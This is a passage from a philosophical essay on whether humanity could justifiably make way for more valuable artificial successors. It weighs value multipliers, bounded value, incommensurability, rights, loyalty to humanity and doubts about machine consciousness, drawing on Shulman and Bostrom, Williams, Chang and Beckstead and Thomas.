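### Whether successors could be that much better

With a multiplier of 1.2, successors need to be only a little more than 20 per cent better than humanity to pass even the wide test. We can imagine lives that much better than ours, since freedom from ageing and disease might be enough. It is harder to know what a life ten times as good would be like, let alone one a million times as good.

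Successors could reach a large total value more easily if there were many of them. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. If the lives were equally good, and we gave digital minds all the energy that would have supported a human future worth 1,000, their future would be worth 120,000.

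*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this mixes up two claims. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual who turns resources into well-being very efficiently, but the ease of copying digital minds shows only that there could be a great many of them. The distinction matters to people who don't think that more happy lives make a future better. For them, the figure of 120,000 is irrelevant, and the successors' lives would have to be individually better.

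We also can't simply multiply the advantages together. A mind that runs a thousand times faster has a thousand times as much experience in a year, but Shulman and Bostrom note that doubling the speed takes close to twice as much hardware. Greater speed therefore mostly benefits the individual and does little to increase well-being per unit of resources.

Some other advantages depend on disputed theories of well-being. If a mind's life goes well whenever its preferences are satisfied, designers could create good lives by making minds that want only for there to be at least fourteen stars. Such minds would be extremely easy to satisfy, but many people would doubt that their lives were good at all. Other advantages are compatible with more demanding theories. A digital mind could have deeper friendships, more knowledge and greater achievements than any human being.

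Human lives could improve as well, which would raise the threshold. If enhancement made the human future worth 9,000 instead of 1,000, the wide threshold would be 1.2 × 9,001 = 10,801.2, and successors worth 10,000 would fall below it. Shiller expects it to be easier to build new minds than to remove the flaws in ours. Shulman and Bostrom add that changing our minds radically could destroy features of human nature that we value. A conservative who relied on enhancement to keep up with AI might therefore replace much of what they wanted to protect.

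The most basic doubt is whether artificial minds would have any experiences. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that AI without a living, metabolising body would be a "Hollow Simulation", however intelligent it seemed. On this view, the danger is that people will mistake such systems for conscious beings and neglect their own lives. If the value of a future depends on experience, such successors would be worth nothing, and even someone with no conservative bias should refuse to be replaced by them.

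If we are merely unsure whether the successors would be conscious, the doubt works like another discount. Suppose they have a one in ten chance of being conscious and worth 10,000, and are otherwise worth nothing. Their expected value, or probability-weighted average, is 1,000, so they fail both tests. But if they would be worth a million when conscious, their expected value is 100,000 and they pass both. Someone could still reasonably refuse to gamble humanity's future on those odds. But Shiller warns that opponents who rely on doubts about artificial minds leave the moral question unanswered, and might have to reconsider if we came to understand consciousness better.

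## Protections that do not weaken as the replacement improves

A larger margin or multiplier only raises the value that successors must reach. Anyone who thinks humanity should not make way for successors, however valuable, needs a reason that does not weaken as the successors improve. Some such reasons concern how we count or compare value, while others have little to do with Cohen's bias.

### A ceiling on counted value

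Each additional unit of a replacement's value could count for less than the one before. Suppose a replacement worth *r* counts for *f*(*r*) = 9*r* ÷ (*r* + 9). A replacement worth 1 then counts for 0.9, one worth 9 counts for 4.5, and one worth 1,000 counts for about 8.92. The counted value keeps increasing but never reaches 9.

If an owner gives up a thing worth *e* only when *f*(*r*) is greater than *e*, they never replace a thing worth 10. They replace a thing worth 5 when 9*r* > 5 × (*r* + 9), or when *r* is above 11.25. For anything worth less than 9, *r* must be above 9*e* ÷ (9 − *e*).

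| Worth of the existing thing | Threshold | Threshold as a multiple of its worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 5 | 11.25 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 72 | 9 |
| 8.9 | 801 | 90 |
| 9 or more | None | None |

So the ceiling acts as a multiplier that rises with the worth of the existing thing, and it gives absolute priority to everything worth 9 or more. It therefore has the same sudden break as any other form of absolute priority: a drawing worth 8.99 could give way to one worth more than 8,091, but nothing could replace a drawing worth 9. The result also depends on how we count things. A developer could replace ten houses worth 1 each with houses worth slightly more than 1.125 each, but if we count the ten houses as a single street worth 10, the developer could never replace it.

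If we apply *f* to the existing thing as well as the replacement, which may seem fairer, the bias disappears, because *f*(*r*) is greater than *f*(*e*) whenever *r* is greater than *e*. But if we also multiply the existing thing's result by 1.2, the bias returns in a stronger form. An existing thing worth 45 then counts for 1.2 × 7.5 = 9, which no replacement can exceed, so everything worth 45 or more gets absolute priority.

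The ceiling also leads to extreme caution about risk. Suppose we have to choose between a future certain to be worth 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of one worth a million, with nothing if the gamble fails. The certain future counts for 8.92 and the gamble for about 8.91, so we should take the certain one. This holds however good the other future would be, because a 99 per cent chance can never count for more than 8.91. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories that permit such choices "timid". The same rule would apply to a choice between two medical research programmes as well as to choices about humanity's survival, where someone might welcome the caution.

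### No common scale

Under a ceiling, we can still measure humanity and its successors on one scale. A more radical view is that no such scale exists, so successors could not be twice or a thousand times as valuable as humanity.

Andersson and Hsieh (2025) describe the usual test for this, called the small-improvement argument, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. In an example from Joseph Raz, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the careers are not equally good either.

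Suppose that successors would have calmer and longer lives than ours but no families, and that neither their future nor ours seems better. If adding one happy day to each successor's life would not make their future better than ours, the two futures were not equally good to begin with.

But a larger improvement might still make one option better than the other. A fulfilling legal career is clearly better than a miserable year of playing the clarinet to empty halls. Perhaps the human future is better than any successor future worth less than 800 and worse than any worth more than 5,000, with no ranking in between. A successor future worth 6,000 would then be better than ours. The range with no ranking would protect humanity from every possible successor only if it had no upper limit.

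The philosopher Ruth Chang's "chaining argument" makes it hard to believe that humanity can't be compared with its best successors. To compare Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one clearly less creative than Mozart. She thinks a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. Since Mozart is comparable to the worst sculptor, he must be comparable to Michelangelo. We could likewise start with successors who live in constant pain, whose future is clearly worse than ours, and improve their lives a little at a time. If no small step can make the futures incomparable, we can compare humanity with even the best successors.

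Chang's argument has critics, and its conclusion doesn't guarantee that the best successors would be better than us. She thinks two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, think hard comparisons are merely vague, like whether a man with thinning hair is bald. But a vague range usually has clear cases on either side, and vastly superior successors may be a clear case.

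Even if humanity and its replacement were completely incomparable, that would not count against replacement. On one theory of rational choice, an option is justified if no alternative is better, so keeping humanity and replacing it would both be justified. Giving humanity a little extra weight wouldn't help, because slightly improving one of two incomparable options doesn't make it better than the other.

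A conservative could instead adopt a separate rule, that we should keep what exists unless the alternative is better. This rule has some independent support. Without it, a musician could switch to law and then to a slightly worse career in music, even though each switch seemed justified. Likewise, people could replace humanity with successors and later replace the successors with a slightly worse humanity. The rule prevents the first step in both cases. Even a weak preference for what exists could then settle the choice whenever neither option is better, but it would also protect the successors once they existed.

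Another problem with denying that there is a common scale is that some comparisons between humans and artificial minds seem easy. If artificial minds were conscious, sparing a million of them years of agony would surely matter more than sparing one person a mild headache. Anyone who thinks human and artificial well-being are never comparable has to give up that judgement.

Raz offers a different defence of refusing to compare. Someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month may be indignant, and Raz thinks refusing to put a price on companionship is part of being capable of it. People who cherish humanity might likewise refuse to ask how many happy machines would make up for its loss. But Raz doesn't think companionship is more valuable than money, or that people who take the money act against reason. On his view, people who agreed to replace humanity might lack a kind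 of attachment but would not be making a mistake.

### Rights and consent

A person's right not to be killed doesn't depend on how good their replacement would be. If a doctor could painlessly kill a patient and use the hospital's resources to create someone a thousand times happier, the killing would still be wrong. Even if rights can be overridden to prevent a disaster, failing to create a wonderful new person is not a disaster.

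Unlike Cohen's bias, this protection doesn't cover paintings and colleges, which have no rights. People can also waive their rights. If every member of a college freely agreed to close it, none could complain of being wronged, but Cohen would still see a reason to keep it. And rights don't depend on who came first. If conscious successors already existed, it would be wrong to kill them to make room for humans, just as it would be wrong to kill us to make room for more of them.

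Rights against displacement are harder to define. Driving people from their homes clearly violates them, but successors might instead outbid people for land and energy until few could afford to raise children. Whether this would wrong anyone depends on what share of resources people are entitled to, and the successors' value doesn't determine that share.

Rights protect people alive now more clearly than they protect the species. Shiller doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children, and accepts that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the choice to each person. But one person's right to choose doesn't oblige anyone else to have human children. If everyone freely chose to have artificial children instead, humanity would end without anyone's rights being violated.

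In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people to suffer or die, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. Contractualists therefore could not use the first two to object to a painless and voluntary replacement.

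Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the assumption that merely possible people have no claims on us. But if human beings who might be born have a claim to exist, artificial minds that might be built seem to have one too. Their claims could also be stronger, because they would have more to gain from existing. So this reply still requires us to compare a human future with an artificial one.

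Extinction could harm even people who die peacefully in old age, because many projects, such as building a political movement or a school of philosophy, need later generations to carry them on. Handfield's *A good exit* discusses the philosopher James Lenman's comparison of these people to a couple who have planned to have children and discover that they can't. Some generation has to be the last, so postponing extinction only passes the loss on to later people. Handfield thinks each last generation still has a reason to postpone it, because those later people would otherwise never have existed.

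This reason may be weaker if humanity has artificial successors, who could continue our science and perform our music. A mathematician who hopes someone will extend her theorems might be content with artificial mathematicians, but a grandfather who hopes his family will continue might not be content with artificial successors.

Individual rights are not enough to protect the species itself. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) considers the view that we should sustain humanity because of its final value, not to create as many happy lives as possible. That view could oppose even voluntary extinction, but if humanity's final value is finite, it would only raise how much better a replacement must be.

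### Loyalty to humanity

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought people could be loyal to humanity without thinking it the most valuable species. In *The Human Prejudice* (2008), he argues that human beings are more important to us, but that there is no cosmic point of view from which they are important or unimportant. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking how rational or self-aware each of them is.

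Critics call favouring human beings speciesism and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams points out that racists who had to defend themselves gave reasons beyond race itself, such as false claims about other people's intelligence. People who favour human beings usually give no reason beyond being human. He doubts that our languages and technology provide a better one, or that any exists, because he sees no sense in which it is simply better for these to flourish than for insects to. He admits that favouring human beings could still be a prejudice despite this difference from racism.

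If Williams is right, our successors' superiority would not by itself give us a reason to make way for them. Someone who called them ten million times as valuable as us would be using a particular standard of value, and we could ask why that standard should override our loyalty.

Utilitarians often appeal to an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought such an observer would find the suffering unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. The philosophers Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu reply that he left out happiness. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, arguing that the world's pleasures would be little consolation to someone who felt all its pain. Even if Grau is right, his argument does little to protect us from artificial successors, because an observer overwhelmed by suffering might welcome successors who never suffered.

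Williams tests people's loyalty with a story about benevolent aliens who have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have and plan to painlessly remove our prejudices, along with some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist in the name of humanity, much as members of a small nation might resist assimilation. Williams then supposes that these wise and fair aliens conclude things will never improve in our part of the universe until humanity is gone. People who rely only on universal moral principles might have to agree. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

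Singer, whom Grau quotes, says he would be on the side that does what is right, even if that meant accepting our removal. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could reach that verdict, but if one did, he would regard loyalty to the species as a tribal instinct to overcome. Savulescu thinks that people could resist out of self-interest, but that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that self-interest is beside the point, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified.

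Stories about hostile aliens are poor tests of loyalty because they also involve self-defence. The blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines aliens who plan to kill us all for Earth's resources, and asks whether it would have been racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. It obviously wouldn't have been, but their right to life explains why. Williams's first story is better because the aliens don't kill anyone, although they still impose their plans on us. A test of loyalty alone would remove the coercion too. Suppose everyone could live comfortably and choose freely between human and artificial children. Someone who thought it wrong for everybody to choose artificial children couldn't appeal to the right to life to explain why.

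In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) ask how strong this loyalty should be by changing who is in the burning building. If the humans inside are permanently unconscious, we feel much less need to use every resource to save them. If we must choose between one of them and a benevolent, intelligent alien, we should save the alien. But if the human is conscious, we may perhaps save the human instead. They conclude that a reasonable partiality toward humanity would be weak, and would apply only once we had met our more stringent duties to all persons, including non-human ones.

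Savulescu also objects that species membership is an arbitrary biological fact. He imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon instead of carbon, which probably wouldn't bother us much. Grau agrees about the case but thinks Williams relies on our everyday idea of a human being, which would include the silicon half. This is a good defence of Williams, but it may weaken the case against AI successors. If artificial minds lived among us for generations as friends and neighbours, our everyday idea of a human being might come to include them, and loyalty to humanity would then no longer be a reason to oppose them.

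Loyalty to humanity also enters arguments about AI policy. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case for delay depends on an implicit speciesist preference for preserving humanity, not on impartial concern for well-being. *why i am not a successionist* openly accepts such a preference, but agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. On Williams's view, these positions can be consistent because loyalty need not be a claim about what is valuable from everyone's point of view.

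But Williams doesn't say how strong this loyalty should be. Grau explicitly leaves open when being human should count and how much, and allows that a non-human being could have equal or higher moral status. If loyalty has a finite weight, good enough successors would outweigh it. If no benefit to others could outweigh it, loyalty would face Singer's complaint about putting one's tribe first, whether the tribe is right or wrong. A defender could hold that no improvement outweighs loyalty but that preventing great suffering elsewhere can still justify sacrifices, though this would go well beyond Cohen's bias.

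### Doubt about the successors' value

Successors might also have no value, for example because they are not conscious. If we go by expected value and the chance that they have value is *p*, replacement is justified only when *p* × *r* > *k* × *e*. With a multiplier of 1.2 and a 1 per cent chance, successors must be worth more than 120 times as much as what they would replace. Most of this requirement comes from doubt about whether they have value, since a person with no bias would already require more than 100 times as much. If the chance were one in a million, the requirement would rise to 1.2 million times, but a large enough estimate of *r* would still exceed it.

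We might doubt estimates of the successors' value more as they become more extravagant. If the chance that successors were worth *r* was always 10 ÷ *r*, their expected value would be 10 whatever *r* was, so they would never justify replacing something worth 10. This is a sensible attitude toward a promoter who keeps promising more. It works less well for digital minds, because people could copy them. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one such mind is conscious, there is also a 1 per cent chance that a million identical copies are all conscious, so copying increases the possible value without giving us more reason for doubt.

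The possibility that successors would suffer is a better reason for caution. If they had a 1 per cent chance of being worth *r* and an equal chance of being worth −*r*, their expected value would be zero however large *r* was. But this protection depends on the odds. If the chance of the bad outcome were only 0.5 per cent, the expected value would be 0.005 × *r*, and successors worth more than 240 times as much as what they replaced would still override the bias.

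Someone could instead reject expected value as a guide to such choices. Small chances matter in ordinary life, but not always in proportion to what is at stake. Francis's *Summary* of Beckstead and Thomas's paper gives two examples. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

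It is difficult to find a general theory that avoids both mistakes. Suppose a future is certain to be worth 1,000, and someone offers us a series of exchanges. Each one multiplies the future's value by a million but reduces the chance of getting it by 1 per cent of its current level, to 99 per cent, then 98.01 per cent, and so on. If the gamble fails, we get nothing. Each exchange may look like an improvement, but after 459 of them the chance is below 1 per cent, and after 1,375 it is below one in a million.

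Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory tells us to give up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormously better. A timid theory permits us to refuse an exchange that slightly increases risk, however much it offers. The third kind of theory denies that "better than" is transitive, so each exchange in a series could be an improvement even though the last gamble is worse than the certain future we started with.

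Timidity would protect humanity most reliably. Ordinary caution about risk is not enough, because sufficiently valuable successors could still justify the gamble. Suppose we count the square root of every value, so that something worth four times as much counts for only twice as much. With a 1 per cent chance and a multiplier of 1.2 on value, successors would have to be worth more than 12,000 times as much as humanity. Under the ceiling of 9, no successors would be valuable enough, because a 1 per cent chance could never count for more than 0.09. But with a multiplier of 1.2, the ceiling would also stop us from staking anything else worth 0.075 or more on that chance, so it would protect a trivial sketch as firmly as humanity.

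Another option is to ignore chances below some level, such as one in a million, so that we don't base our choices on the most far-fetched promises. But a 1 per cent chance is far above that level, and people wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks. If the chance that successors had value were 1 per cent, the requirement would still be 120 times the value of what they replaced.
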